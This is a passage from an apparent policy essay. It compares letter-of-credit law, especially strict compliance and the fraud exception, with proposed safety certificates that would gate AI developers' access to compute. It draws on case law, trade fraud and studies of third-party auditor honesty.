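Recent figures are similar but less solid. In 2022 the ICC Banking Commission estimated that banks refuse 65–80% of presentations at first. Its latest survey on the subject was from 2017 and asked about the trend. In that survey, 58.9% of respondents saw no change in refusals, 26.7% saw a decrease and 12.3% saw an increase. *25 tips to avoid common documentary credit issues* (Fornt, 2025) repeats the commission's estimate without new data.

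Late documents, missing documents and conflicting details are among the most common problems, and badly drafted credits cause many of them. Banks charge a fee for each discrepant presentation. The commission reports complaints that some banks now treat these fees as an essential source of income, which would give them little reason to overlook a misspelling.

### Why buyers bother with rules they waive

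Most of the sellers in Mann's sample had no right to payment when they first presented their documents, which is hard to reconcile with the textbook account that sellers can rely on such a right. Mann concludes that the credit is useful mainly because a bank's willingness to issue it gives the seller evidence that the buyer is reliable.

Katz (2000), in *Informality as a Bilateral Assurance Mechanism*, objects that a bank could send that signal much more cheaply with a letter of reference. Katz thinks the strict terms work as a threat. Before the papers arrive, the buyer has usually learned something about the seller's performance from agents, phone calls and others in the trade. It can act on this information even though it could not prove much of it in court. The buyer overlooks small errors, such as a wrong date, if the news is good, and insists on exact compliance if it is bad. An honest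 seller can therefore spend less on paperwork than a dishonest one, which has to get every document right.

The kinds of discrepancy fit this explanation. According to Katz, almost 60% of the discrepancies were technical and had little connection to the bargain. Another 28% were substantive, but more than half of those were late or short shipments. Gillette notes that incorrect shipments made up only 4% of the discrepancies. Buyers were mostly waiving errors in the paperwork for good shipments, so Mann's data do not show that they would accept a shipment of scrap metal.

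Katz's account also implies that a waiver is safe only if the person who grants it has some idea whether the goods are sound and suffers if they aren't. The Chilean exporter meets both conditions, but a cloud operator meets at most the first.

A developer's tenth contract with the same operator should face the same attestation check as its first, even if the companies have come to trust each other. Corré (2000), in *Reconciling the Old Theory and the New Evidence*, observes that traders should need letters of credit less as they get to know each other, except where the credit assures a regulator that a transaction is genuine. A safety attestation is also for an outsider's benefit, and the outsider needs it however well the companies know each other.

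### A certificate with three defects

Suppose a fictional developer, Norvane Ltd, presents a certificate under the model clause on Monday 19 April 2027 to gain access to another 40,000 chips. The assessor finished its inspection on 12 March. The operator has until Monday 26 April to respond.

| Point | The clause requires | The certificate says | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Norvane Ltd | Norvane Research Ltd | Refuse |
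| Date | 20 March or later | 15 March | Refuse |
| Finding | All 22 controls in operation | 21 in operation; the assessor could not test control 9 on the backup servers, but "has no reason to doubt it" | Refuse |

A certificate may name the wrong company by mistake, but the clerk can't tell that from the certificate. In *Bulgrains & Co Ltd v Shinhan Bank* (2013), a credit for $825,000 was in favour of "Bulgrains Co", but the seller's invoice came from "Bulgrains & Co". The invoice gave the same street address and director, and the banking network could not transmit an ampersand. The High Court still held that the bank could refuse, because this was not an obvious typing error. The invoice also misdescribed the goods. The judge relied on a Singapore decision about "Pan Associated Ltd" and "Pan Associated Pte Ltd", which had reached the same result even though the two names could not legally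 have belonged to different companies.

A discrepancy in the company name could easily matter with AI developers, because one company in a group might rent the chips while another holds the model weights, and the assessor might have visited only one of them. The assessor can issue a corrected certificate in a day if the name was a clerical error, but can't honestly do so if it inspected the wrong company.

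The certificate fails because it is 35 days old and the limit is 30, even though the controls were probably still running on day 31.

The assessor could remedy the discrepancy by signing the same text again on 20 April, without going back to Norvane. The clerk would have to accept the new certificate because the clause limits the age of the signature but not the age of the inspection, which would by then have ended 39 days earlier. A better clause would count the 30 days from the last day of the inspection.

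**The qualified finding** is the only one of the three that definitely concerns safety. Control 9 might be the rule that two employees must approve any copying of the weights, and its absence on the backup servers could make the weights easier to steal. The clerk can reject the certificate without assessing this risk, because the clause requires a statement about 22 controls and the certificate covers only 21. English courts also treat a document as a bad tender if, properly read, it calls for further inquiry.

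The operator should put all three objections in one notice. But a compute contract should not copy the penalty in article 16 unchanged. If the clerk spots the name and the date but overlooks the reservation about control 9, and Norvane corrects the first two, the bank's rule would prevent the operator from raising the third. A bank that makes this mistake pays with its own money, but here 40,000 chips would be released on an incomplete inspection. The contract could bar late objections to names and dates, so that an operator can't use them to stall a customer it competes with, but allow anyone to raise a missing safety finding until the chips are switched on.

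### Who may waive

At the earlier hypothetical price of $2.50 an hour per chip, the operator loses $2.4 million in rent for each day the 40,000 chips sit idle. If the assessor needs another twelve days to inspect the backup servers, the operator would save $28.8 million by waiving all three defects instead of refusing the attestation. Mann's buyers waived defects almost every time, even with their own money at risk, so an operator with much less to lose from a waiver is unlikely to be stricter.

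The power to waive a condition should therefore belong to the body that wrote it. The operator would send its notice of refusal to Norvane and the public authority, and could release the chips only on a corrected certificate or the authority's written waiver. The authority might excuse the discrepancy in the name once the assessor had confirmed in writing which company it visited, and could perhaps excuse the discrepancy in the date too. It should not excuse the qualified finding unless its own engineers had considered the possible consequences of leaving control 9 untested.

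The engineers would need the assessor's full report for this. A bank may not give the buyer this chance to look for further faults, because the buyer could use them to get out of a bad bargain, but the authority has no such motive. Norvane would be somewhat less certain about when its chips would arrive, though a deadline for the authority's answer would limit that uncertainty.

Frequent waivers would create a different problem. If two-thirds of certificates arrived with trivial mistakes, such as misspelled names, the authority's staff would get used to approving them and could miss a serious reservation. The best precaution is to demand fewer details. The ICC Banking Commission advises banks to consider whether every requirement in a credit is necessary, and some plainly aren't. In a query submitted to the ICC (2021), a bank had refused documents because a set of photocopies was missing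 and some papers were still stapled together. A national committee thought the refusals were unjustified.

### Exact wording or judgment

Requiring exact wording makes the check quick and consistent. Norvane's certificate takes perhaps half an hour to read, and two clerks working independently should reach the same three conclusions. The developer can predict the result before it presents anything, and the operator can't quietly apply a tougher standard to a rival. A powerful customer would also find it harder to dispute a missing word than a clerk's opinion.

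However, requiring exact wording also favors developers with good drafting over those with good security. If the annex overlooked an obvious weakness, a developer with excellent lawyers and mediocre security would pass, while a better-protected rival might fail because of a discrepancy in a date.

It may also discourage candour. The certificate failed because the assessor admitted that control 9 was untested on the backup servers. A less scrupulous assessor would have written "all 22", and the certificate would have passed. After a few expensive refusals, developers would look for assessors who leave their doubts out of the certificate, and those doubts might appear only in a private letter to the developer.

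Letting the operator's clerk make the judgment would be worse. The authority is better placed to judge, and software may help it read the documents. According to the ICC, banks and financial technology companies were already using AI in trade-finance risk management in early 2026. Similar tools could compare an assessor's 200-page report with its one-page certificate and flag any reservation the certificate left out. But they would not make judgment as predictable as matching words, and a developer that disagreed with the result would still want a person to decide.

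The contract could also reduce how much Norvane loses when the assessor is candid about its doubts. The certificate could include a space for reservations, and the assessor would have to send its full report to the authority at the same time. A reservation about one control would hold back only part of the next stage, say 10,000 of the 40,000 chips, until the authority had dealt with it. Norvane would lose $600,000 a day in compute it had planned to use, instead of $2.4 million, and would have less reason to look for an assessor who leaves the space blank.

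## What the law does when a document is false

Norvane's first certificate failed because the assessor admitted that nobody had tested control 9, the two-person rule for copying model weights, on the backup servers. Suppose the assessor sends an employee back to test it there. The employee can't get into the server room but reports that the control was working. The employee's manager, acting in good faith, signs a new certificate stating that all 22 controls were in operation. Norvane believes it, and the operator's clerk finds no discrepancy.

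If nobody discovers that a document is false before the chips are switched on, the relevant trade law is article 34 of the ICC rules, which frees a bank from liability for false documents. In *Gian Singh v Banque de l'Indochine* (1974), a credit required a certificate signed by Balwant Singh, holder of a particular Malaysian passport. Somebody skilfully forged the certificate, and the bank examined it with reasonable care and paid. The bank was entitled to reimbursement because it had to check only that the signature appeared to be the right one.

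Article 34 does not settle what a bank should do if it discovers that a document is false before it pays. Richards (2019), in *Revisiting the Fraud Exception*, notes that the ICC has repeatedly left fraud to national courts. Those courts disagree, mostly about whether an innocent seller should be paid on a document that someone else falsified.

### Cowhair instead of bristles

American courts once held that a bank had to pay even if it knew something was wrong with the goods. *A Comparative Analysis of the Standard of Fraud Required* (Gao and Buckley, 2003) describes a 1925 case in which a bank doubted that a shipment of newsprint was as strong as the contract required. New York's highest court held that the bank had to pay because the documents were in order. Judge Cardozo dissented, pointing out that on this reasoning the bank would have had to pay even if the bales had contained rags.

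*Sztejn v J. Henry Schroder Banking Corp.* (1941) was nearly that case. Two buyers had ordered bristles from an Indian seller. The seller loaded fifty cases on a ship, obtained the required documents and sent the documents through its own bank for payment. The buyers alleged that the cases held "cowhair, other worthless material and rubbish", and asked a New York court for an injunction, an order forbidding payment. The seller's bank asked the judge to dismiss the claim.

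Justice Shientag refused. A complaint about poor quality would have been a matter between buyer and seller, but this seller had deliberately shipped none of the goods. The paying bank had also heard about the fraud before the documents arrived, and the bank presenting them was only collecting payment for the seller. Shientag concluded that in those circumstances the independence of the credit should not "protect the unscrupulous seller".

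The buyers had not proved their allegations about the cowhair. The judge had to assume they were true because the seller's bank had asked him to dismiss the case at the start. This founding case on fraud therefore gives little guidance on how much evidence a buyer needs, and lawyers still disagree about how serious the fraud must be under that ruling. A year later Shientag rejected a claim by a bank that said a buyer and seller had deceived it. He reasoned that fraud is hard to prove and that a paying bank cannot be expected to assess such an accusation.

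### A shipping date and correction fluid

The seller lied in *Sztejn*, but a third party did so in the leading English case, *United City Merchants v Royal Bank of Canada* (1983).

An English company sold machinery for a glass-fibre plant to a buyer in Peru, under a credit that required shipment by 15 December 1976. The machinery was loaded on the *American Accord* on 16 December, but a Mr Baker, who worked for the carrier's agents, prepared bills of lading that gave the date as the 15th. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *American Accord* (2025), the law firm's history of the case, in which it acted for the buyer's bank, adds that someone had covered the original date with correction fluid. The buyer learned that the ship had left too late, and Royal Bank of Canada, which had confirmed the credit, refused to pay.

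The trial judge found that Baker had lied, but that there was too little evidence that the seller knew. On that issue alone, he held, the bank should have paid. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a bank need not accept a document it knows to be false, whoever falsified it. The House of Lords sided with the trial judge, and Lord Diplock said the bank may refuse only if the seller presents documents containing "material representations of fact that to his knowledge are untrue".

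Diplock's main concern was the seller's assured right to payment. If Baker had written the wrong date by accident, the bank would have had to pay because the papers looked correct. Diplock saw no reason for a different result when Baker did it on purpose, since the seller knew no more about the error in one case than in the other. He also thought that if the buyer must reimburse a bank for paying on apparently good documents, the bank should owe the seller a matching duty to pay on them.

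### Certificates with no value at all

Baker's bill of lading gave one false date, but it was real and the buyer could use it to collect the goods. Lawyers call a document a nullity if it has no legal value, for instance because the company that supposedly issued it does not exist. The House of Lords did not decide whether a bank must pay an innocent seller who presents a nullity.

The English Court of Appeal took up the question in *Montrod v Grundkötter* (2001). A German company had sold frozen pork to a Russian buyer under a $500,000 credit. Montrod, a London company helping to finance the sale, insisted that the credit require an inspection certificate signed by Montrod. Barnes (2002), in *2002 LC Case Summaries*, calls this a "locking" device, because Montrod could withhold its signature until it was satisfied. But the seller dealt only with the Russian buyer, which claimed authority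 to let the seller sign for Montrod. The seller's employees signed the certificate, the documents appeared to be in order, and the buyer later disappeared without accounting to Montrod.

The court held that the seller was entitled to payment because it had acted honestly and English law had no separate exception for nullities. The judges worried that nobody could define a nullity precisely enough for banks to know when they had to pay. The decision is an uncomfortable precedent for safety attestations. Montrod had made release depend on an outsider's signature, as a public authority would, and it lost its protection because somebody else signed instead.

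Singapore's Court of Appeal took the opposite view in *Beam Technology v Standard Chartered Bank* (2002). The credit required an air waybill, and the buyer had told the seller that a freight company called Link Express would issue it, but no such company existed. The judges thought it "defies reason and good sense" to make a bank pay on a forged document that it knows is worthless, even if the seller had no part in the forgery. They declined to define a nullity and left the question to the facts of each case, since courts already decide what is "reasonable" that way.

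Section 5-109 of the US Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for the American states, is broader than either. A bank may refuse to pay if a required document is "forged or materially fraudulent", or if payment would help the beneficiary commit a material fraud on the bank or the applicant. Only the second ground requires wrongdoing by the beneficiary. The bank must still pay certain innocent third parties, such as another bank that was authorised to pay the seller and did so in good faith, but the seller gets no such protection.

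According to Richards, the American rule would have let the bank refuse Baker's bill of lading, though a seller could argue that one day's delay was not material. In an example from the code's official comment, shipping only five barrels of oil on an order for 1,000 is a material fraud and shipping 998 is not, but the comment sets no threshold between the two. Barnes thinks that American judges might also have found for the seller in *Montrod*, but only because the employees honestly believed they could sign.

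### How much proof, and how soon

English courts require very strong evidence to stop a payment. In 2014 the Privy Council held that the applicant must clearly establish that the "only realistic inference" is that the beneficiary could not honestly have believed in its demand and that the bank knew this. The applicant usually has only the bank's five-day examination period to gather this evidence. Canada requires "clear and compelling evidence", according to Aird & Berlis' *Credit where credit is due except in cases of fraud*. Masum, a trade-finance manager at a bank in Dhaka, cites an English case from 1974 in which the judge refused an injunction because the buyer had alleged fraud but not established it.

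Proof of fraud may still not be enough to stop payment. According to a practice note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, an English judge also considers the balance of convenience, including whether money could later compensate the applicant. It usually could, so the applicant usually loses. The firm adds that evidence against the bank counts if it arrives before payment, but the timing is less clear for evidence against the beneficiary. One judge has held that courts must assess the beneficiary's honesty as of the moment it presents its documents.

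Richards reports that nobody had ever successfully used the English fraud exception to prevent payment under a documentary credit, which suggests that a buyer should not rely on it. Fraud isn't necessarily rampant, though, since strict compliance and concern for reputation may prevent much of it.

Singapore has made one part of the test easier to meet. In *Winson Oil Trading Pte Ltd v Oversea-Chinese Banking Corp Ltd* (2024), an oil trader had claimed payment for two cargoes that it said were on board ship. It had seen only copies of the front pages of the bills of lading, which an employee of its customer had forged. After one bank told it that there was no cargo, the trader presented documents again without making a serious effort to check. The trial judge found that the trader either disbelieved its own statements or was indifferent to whether they were true. Carelessness alone is not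 fraud, but the Court of Appeal held that such indifference is, because someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true cannot honestly believe it.

### Certainty against forged paper

Supporters of the narrow English rule think credits would lose their value if courts often interfered. One English judge warned of "thrombosis" in international trade. The narrow rule also protects honest sellers. The Peruvian buyer's machinery was only a day late, and refusing payment would have punished the seller for a lie it apparently knew nothing about. Hwaidi, in *Four Uncertainties around the Fraud Exception in Documentary Letters of Credit*, argues that when the buyer, bank and seller are all innocent, the buyer should expect to bear the loss, because it agreed to payment on documents that merely appear to conform.

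The critics' main argument is that Diplock confused two questions. The legal scholar Roy Goode pointed out that a court should first decide whether the seller has met the conditions for payment, and only then whether the bank has a defence such as fraud. A seller who must present a true bill of lading but presents a false one has not met the conditions, even if it didn't know the bill was false. The seller can also do more than the buyer to prevent false documents, because it chooses who issues them.

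Richards adds that the 2007 revision of the ICC rules strengthened Goode's argument. The revision removed all but one reference to documents that comply "on their face", and made the bank's duty to pay depend on whether the presentation complies. The remaining reference describes how the bank examines the documents. Richards also mentions a service that authenticates trade documents for banks within the examination period. Under the 1983 rule, a bank that used this service to prove a document was forged could still have to pay.

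The American experience is the best evidence on whether a broader exception does much damage. Credits have remained popular in the United States, and Richards finds no strong demand there for reform. An English appeal judge remarked in 1985 that American courts seemed readier to stop payments, with no sign of commercial disruption. The warning about thrombosis therefore looks exaggerated. The broader rule may still increase banks' fees or delays for sellers, but nobody in this debate has measured either effect.

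Flint (2019), in *Fraud, Letters of Credit, and the Uniform Commercial Code*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from four recent American disputes, concluding that buyers mostly allege fraud to escape bad bargains that they could have avoided by investigating the seller. Flint would therefore abolish injunctions and let only the bank refuse payment, and only when it actually knows of a fraud. However, Buckley and Gao, in *The Development of the Fraud Rule in Letter of Credit Law*, argue that buyers need some protection too, or they will stop agreeing to letters of credit. And Flint's argument works only if the person who failed to investigate also suffers the loss.

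### When payment would break the law

*United City Merchants* also dealt with illegality. At the buyer's request, the seller had doubled the price of the machinery to $662,086 and agreed to send the extra half to an account in Miami. This evaded Peru's controls on moving money abroad, which an international agreement obliged Britain to respect. The House of Lords refused to enforce the part of the credit that served this scheme and ordered payment of the rest.

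In *The autonomy principle of letters of credit: an illegality exception?*, Nelson Enonchong argues that courts should recognise a narrow exception for illegality alongside the one for fraud. When the paper was written, recent English decisions favoured such an exception, but the American code did not provide for it. Opponents fear that banks would start refusing payment whenever they suspected that the sale broke some law. Enonchong considers this fear exaggerated, provided that the conditions for the exception are strict.

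For compute, such an exception could matter more than the fraud exception. If a government licence allowed delivery only on a *true* attestation, releasing chips on a false one would be unlawful even if the developer didn't know it was false, and a court could hardly order the operator to release them. If the licence required only an attestation in the correct form, the release would remain lawful. Whoever drafts the licence can therefore largely settle in advance whether a false attestation blocks delivery.

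### Norvane's certificate under each rule

Suppose Norvane presents the new certificate on Monday 10 May 2027. On Wednesday the employee's colleague sends the operator the entry log for the server room, which proves that nobody went in. Norvane still knows nothing about it. The table shows what would happen if the operator had to follow each rule, and compares this with a case where a stranger forged the whole certificate.

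| Rule | The assessor's employee invented a finding | A stranger forged the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1983 and 2001 | Release the chips | Probably release them |
| Singapore | Probably release them, because the certificate itself is genuine | Refuse |
| US section 5-109 | May refuse if the false finding is material | May refuse if the forgery is material |
| Goode's approach | May refuse | May refuse |
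| Flint's proposal | May refuse, but no court may intervene | May refuse, but no court may intervene |

Under the 1983 rule, the operator would have to switch on 40,000 chips even though it had proof that the safety finding was invented. Warning Norvane might not help if its honesty is judged by what it knew on the Monday. Singapore's rule on worthless documents probably would not help either, because the assessor did issue the certificate, just as the carrier's agents did issue Baker's bill of lading.

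The American rule and the two academic proposals allow the operator to refuse but do not require it to. Permission is usually enough for a bank because, as Masum notes, a bank that knowingly pays a fraudulent seller may become part of the fraud. But the operator stands to earn $2.4 million a day, so a rule for compute would have to require it to refuse.

### A loss that nobody can repay

The English test on the balance of convenience assumes that the applicant's loss is financial. If the Chilean exporter's bank pays on a false document, a court can later order the manufacturer to return the $5 million, although collecting it may be difficult. It is therefore reasonable for the bank to pay first and for the parties to argue afterwards.

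The same test gives the opposite result in Norvane's case. Norvane's loss from a delay is mostly financial, and somebody could compensate Norvane for it. If thieves copy the weights of a powerful model, a court cannot recover every copy, and if someone uses a copy to attack a hospital, no payment will undo the harm.

A rough calculation shows how this affects the proof required. Suppose the extra chips would let Norvane finish a new model within ten days, and that without control 9 there is a 2% chance that thieves copy the model and cause $5 billion of harm. Releasing the chips on a false certificate would cost the public $100 million on average. A ten-day pause would cost $24 million in lost rent, whether or not the certificate was false. The pause is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the certificate is false exceeds 24%, which is far below the certainty that English courts demand.

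These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the theft would cause only $500 million of harm, the average loss would be $10 million and the pause would never be worth its cost. The calculation also ignores models already on the backup servers, which are exposed whether or not Norvane gets more chips. And an operator that can cut off access later can wait for better evidence more safely than a company that sells chips outright. A low standard of proof therefore makes sense only for findings that could lead to severe harm if they were false.

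### A fraud rule for compute

Commercial contracts often make an inspector's findings final unless there is fraud. The oil sale in the Court of Appeal's *Septo Trading Inc. v Tintrade Ltd* (2021) made them binding "save fraud or manifest error". That phrase leaves open whose fraud counts and what happens while people are still investigating. An invented clause for compute could answer both questions:

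> If the Operator receives information that a finding in the Certificate may be false, it must send the information to the Authority within one working day. If the Authority has reasonable grounds to believe that a finding is false, and that a true finding would not have satisfied Annex B, it may suspend release once, for up to ten days. The Operator must then release the compute unless the Authority shows that the finding is more likely false than true. These rules apply regardless of who caused the falsehood or whether the Developer knew of it.

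Suspicion alone would not delay anything. An anonymous message that "Norvane's audit was a sham" would go to the authority, but it would not be reasonable grounds for a suspension. Otherwise a rival could delay Norvane for ten days by sending an email. The entry log would be enough, because it contradicts a specific finding and someone can check it quickly.

The authority would decide whether to suspend, as it would decide whether to waive. Ten days should be long enough for another inspector to visit the server room. The authority would pay Norvane for the delay if the finding turned out to be true, which would also discourage it from suspending on thin evidence.

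At the end of the ten days, the authority would have to prove its case, but only on the balance of probabilities. If it succeeded, the certificate would no longer count, and Norvane could present a new one without penalty. If Norvane had known about the lie, or had been indifferent to the truth in the Singapore sense, the contract could also let the operator terminate.

The clause borrows its test of materiality from English law, under which a falsehood is material if a truthful document would not have entitled the seller to payment. A truthful certificate would have listed 21 controls and failed, so the falsehood here is material. An invented detail about the inspector's travel arrangements would not be. The English test is easier to apply than the American one, which would require the authority to argue about how much control 9 matters.

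An operator that released chips before it had any warning would keep the protection that article 34 gives a bank, unless it withheld the entry log.

This makes supply less certain, as supporters of the narrow rule would object. A government could also misuse a power to suspend, much as Chinese courts in the 1980s froze payments over ordinary complaints about quality. The time limit and the compensation reduce both problems. Norvane's lenders would know that an unfounded accusation could interrupt supply for at most ten days, whereas a seller who loses under the American rule may not be paid under the credit at all.

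The assessor should also be liable for its employee's lie. In *AIC Ltd v ITS Testing Services (UK) Ltd*, an English court explained that an inspection company takes on responsibility to the buyer for what its certificate states, even without a contract between them. CMS's *Trade Finance* describes an earlier case over a $5.8 million sale of lead, in which the inspection company SGS lost its appeal. But these cases protect buyers, and the hospitals in Norvane's case were not buyers, so the assessor's contract would have to create a duty to the public authority. Even then, a firm that earns $1 million for an audit could not pay for $5 billion of harm, so liability would mainly give it a reason to check that its employees had entered the server room.

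## How often trade documents and outside certificates have been false

An entry log exposed the false finding in Norvane's certificate. In trade finance, comparable evidence has often turned up only after the money was gone. Court records show how large the losses can become, but they are a poor guide to how often documents are false, because a fraud reaches court only after somebody has discovered it and lost enough to sue.

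### Nickel on paper

In 2021 and 2022 the commodity trader Trafigura agreed to buy high-grade nickel from companies connected with the businessman Prateek Gupta. It paid about $500 million for the 107 cargoes later disputed in court. The bills of lading and insurance certificates described the cargoes as nickel. Inspectors began opening the containers at the end of 2022 and found "rubble or low-value metals", according to Hill Dickinson's *Commodity trader successful in fraudulent nickel trade claims*. Trafigura still held 91 of the cargoes and resold nearly all of them for just under $10 million, around 2% of what it had paid, according to the judgment in *Trafigura v Gupta* (Saini, 2026).

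For cargo in sealed containers, these papers gave Trafigura little more than the seller's own description. Maersk refused to deliver three other cargoes because someone else had already presented bills of lading for the same containers.

Gupta admitted that the scheme involved many hundreds of false shipping documents, but claimed that Trafigura had proposed it. He said the sales were really loans, in which Trafigura bought each cargo with cheap credit from Citibank, Gupta's companies bought it back later with interest, and nobody cared what was in the containers. *Trafigura was victim of a nickel fraud on a grand scale* reports that the judge rejected the claim that Trafigura's executives knew. The damages now stand at just over $700 million, according to Global Trade Review's *Trafigura says Gupta defence funded by Abu Dhabi royal*.

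The defence failed, but it explains how false papers can circulate for a long time. If the seller buys the goods back before anyone opens the container, the buyer makes a small profit and has no reason to complain. Saini puts the total trade between the two sides at 542 cargoes, worth about $3.3 billion, and the dispute concerned only the 107 that went wrong.

### Two sales that never happened

Hin Leong, a large Singapore oil trader, used invented sales to raise cash from HSBC. It did this by "discounting" invoices, which means a bank pays the seller at once and collects when the customer pays. HSBC asked for a signed request, the sales contract, the invoice, proof of delivery and a further form. In March 2020 Hin Leong sent it two sets of these papers, for oil supposedly sold to China Aviation Oil and Unipec. Both contracts and their supporting documents were fictitious, and HSBC paid out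 about $112 million within four days of the first request.

A phone call to either customer would have exposed the fraud, but HSBC had agreed to a "silent" arrangement, under which the customers would not normally know that Hin Leong had discounted their invoices. Hoo (2026), in *Lim Oon Kuin and another matter v Public Prosecutor*, agreed with the trial judge that this arrangement made the lies especially hard to detect, because only the supposed customers could confirm that the contracts existed.

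A court convicted the founder, Lim Oon Kuin, on 10 May 2024 of two counts of cheating and one of instigating forgery. In March 2026 Hoo upheld the convictions and cut the sentence from 17 and a half years to 13 and a half. Newspapers tend to cite the larger figure of $2.77 billion, the total for all 130 charges against Lim, but prosecutors set 127 of those charges aside, so no court has tested the allegations behind most of it.

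Hin Leong's dealings with HSBC involved no letter of credit, but the *Winson* case did. In that case a trader claimed payment on forged bills of lading, and Legal Wires describes it as part of a series of circular trades among Winson, Hin Leong and Trafigura. In a newer case, the broker Sucden alleges that Gupta persuaded it not to enforce a debt by presenting containers of cheap metal as nickel. No court has yet made findings of fact on this claim. According to 7KBW's *Sucden Financial Limited v TMT Metals AG*, the Court of Appeal decided in 2026 only that it could go ahead in England. Even if Sucden wins, the case would add little to the evidence on how widespread such frauds are, because it concerns the same man.

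### What bank defaults leave out

Banks often cite the ICC's Trade Register, a pool of records from 26 banks, as evidence that trade finance is safe. According to its 2025 edition, default rates stay below 0.3%. The rates for letters of credit vary with the period and the method:

| Edition | Import credits | Export credits |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, average for 2008–2018 | 0.37% | 0.05% |
| 2023, weighted by the money at stake | 0.10% | 0.02% |

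The rates in the top row come from The Paypers (2019) and those below from Trade Finance Global. Export credits have lower rates because the bank that confirms one relies on another bank to pay, while the issuer of an import credit relies on a company. Trade Finance Global calls its figures "loss given default", which must be a mistake. That term means the share of a debt that a bank loses after a default, and a share of 0.10% would mean banks recover almost everything.

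A loss rate is lower than a default rate. The ICC counts a borrower as in default when a payment is 90 days late or the bank thinks the borrower is unlikely to pay, and many of these borrowers soon catch up. The ICC calculates expected loss by multiplying the default rate by the amount outstanding at default and by the share lost. With a default rate of 0.10% and a hypothetical 40% share lost, a bank would expect to lose $400 on every $1 million outstanding. The actual loss rates are in the paid edition. Global Trade Review's *Distribution a "necessity" as capital charges creep up* reports that the public summary also omits the full default rates, and that most of the contributing banks are headquartered in Europe.

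The register's figures measure credit risk, the risk that a bank does not get its money back, rather than fraud. In 2024 nearly all the defaults on export credits were in Russia, probably because of sanctions, according to the ICC.

If the Italian manufacturer had shipped scrap metal with flawless papers, the Chilean exporter would have lost $5 million and both banks would have reported a successful transaction. The rules that protect banks from false documents also keep most of the resulting losses out of banks' statistics.

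A false document may also cause no loss, at least for a while. The misdated bill of lading in *United City Merchants* described machinery that was on the ship. Gupta's alleged loans would have looked sound as long as the companies kept buying the cargoes back. When a fraud ends in default, as at Hin Leong, the bank reports it as an ordinary unpaid debt.

The high rate at which banks refuse documents is also a poor measure of fraud, because refusals can result from mistakes such as a misspelled name, which an honest seller may make and a forger has every reason to avoid. Nobody seems to know what share of trade documents is false. The low default rates are consistent with very little fraud, or with a fair amount whose losses fall on buyers.

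### Rechecking pollution auditors in Gujarat

To find out how often certificates are false, someone has to repeat the work behind a random sample of them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this for environmental audits in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, and also tested a way to make the auditors more honest.

The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor measured each plant's air and water pollution and reported the results to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client, and one who reported an acceptable number without measuring much could charge less.

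The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop around.

2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.

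3. Engineers from an independent technical body went back to a random 20% of the measurements, soon after the auditor's visit, and took the same readings again.

4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The engineers also rechecked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, while the engineers' readings were spread much more widely. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit.

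The new system reduced these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, with the same people and instruments, and reported more truthfully only under the new one, where somebody else chose and paid them and might check their work. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution at plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. This is a moderate effect (a standard deviation measures how widely plants differ from one another), and most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. So more accurate certificates led to less pollution. A safety attestation likewise needs to reduce the harm it covers, which is the hardest outcome to demonstrate.

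This is the best evidence there is on paid certifiers, but the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. An authority that copied only the random assignment might get much less than an 80% improvement. Two years may also be too short for plants and auditors to find new ways to collude. And the auditors were measuring something that an engineer could measure again the following week. An assessor's finding that a security control is working can be rechecked in a similar way, unlike an opinion that a developer's overall risk is low.

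### Inspectors hired by governments

From the 1960s, many developing countries hired private companies such as SGS to inspect imports before they left the exporting country, usually because of corruption at home. An importer could declare $100,000 of televisions as $40,000 of radios and share the savings on duty with a customs officer. Under a preshipment inspection program, the company examined the goods at the exporter's warehouse and reported their quantity, price and tariff category, which customs could compare with the importer's declaration.

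Here the government chose and paid the inspector, which removes the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat. The results were mixed.

*Integrity for Hire* (Yang 2008) compared countries before and after they introduced such programs and found large increases in import duties. Other taxes did not rise in the same way, so general growth or a better tax service probably does not explain the change. Importers also undervalued and misclassified their goods less. Over the first five years, the additional duties were 2.6 times the cost of the programs.

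Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga (2006) found much less consistent effects in *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*. Inspection reduced fraud in the Philippines, made no significant difference in Indonesia and was followed by more fraud in Argentina. A truthful report does little good if a bribed customs officer ignores it. It may even do harm if honest officers assume that the inspector has dealt with fraud and stop checking shipments themselves.

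The clearest evidence that importers switch to other methods of evasion also comes from the Philippines. When the government extended inspection to smaller shipments, importers split or undervalued shipments less often, because inspectors could catch this, but many began sending goods through duty-exempt export processing zones. Yang's *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008) could not reject the possibility that total evasion had stayed the same.

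An AI developer with something to hide could do the same by moving its riskiest work to a model or data center that the certificate does not cover.

Exporters disliked the programs because they added delay and expense, and exporters often faced a second inspection at the port. A government that was paying a foreign company to do the job also had little reason to fix its own customs service. A 1994 World Trade Organization agreement regulated the programs, requiring among other things that inspectors avoid unreasonable delay and protect confidential information. The Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, forbids members to require preshipment inspection for tariff classification or customs valuation. It still allows other kinds, such as inspections of quality or safety, but encourages members not to introduce new ones.

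That history is weak evidence against inspecting AI developers. Customs officers can open a container when it arrives, so foreign inspectors were always a substitute for a public service that a country could build itself. But few governments could yet assess a frontier developer without outside help. The complaint about delay applies more directly, because even a day's wait is expensive for a developer.

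### A privacy seal with nobody checking

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show that they met its privacy standards, and told the public that it reviewed every certified site each year. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the complaint in 2014 and agreed to pay $200,000.

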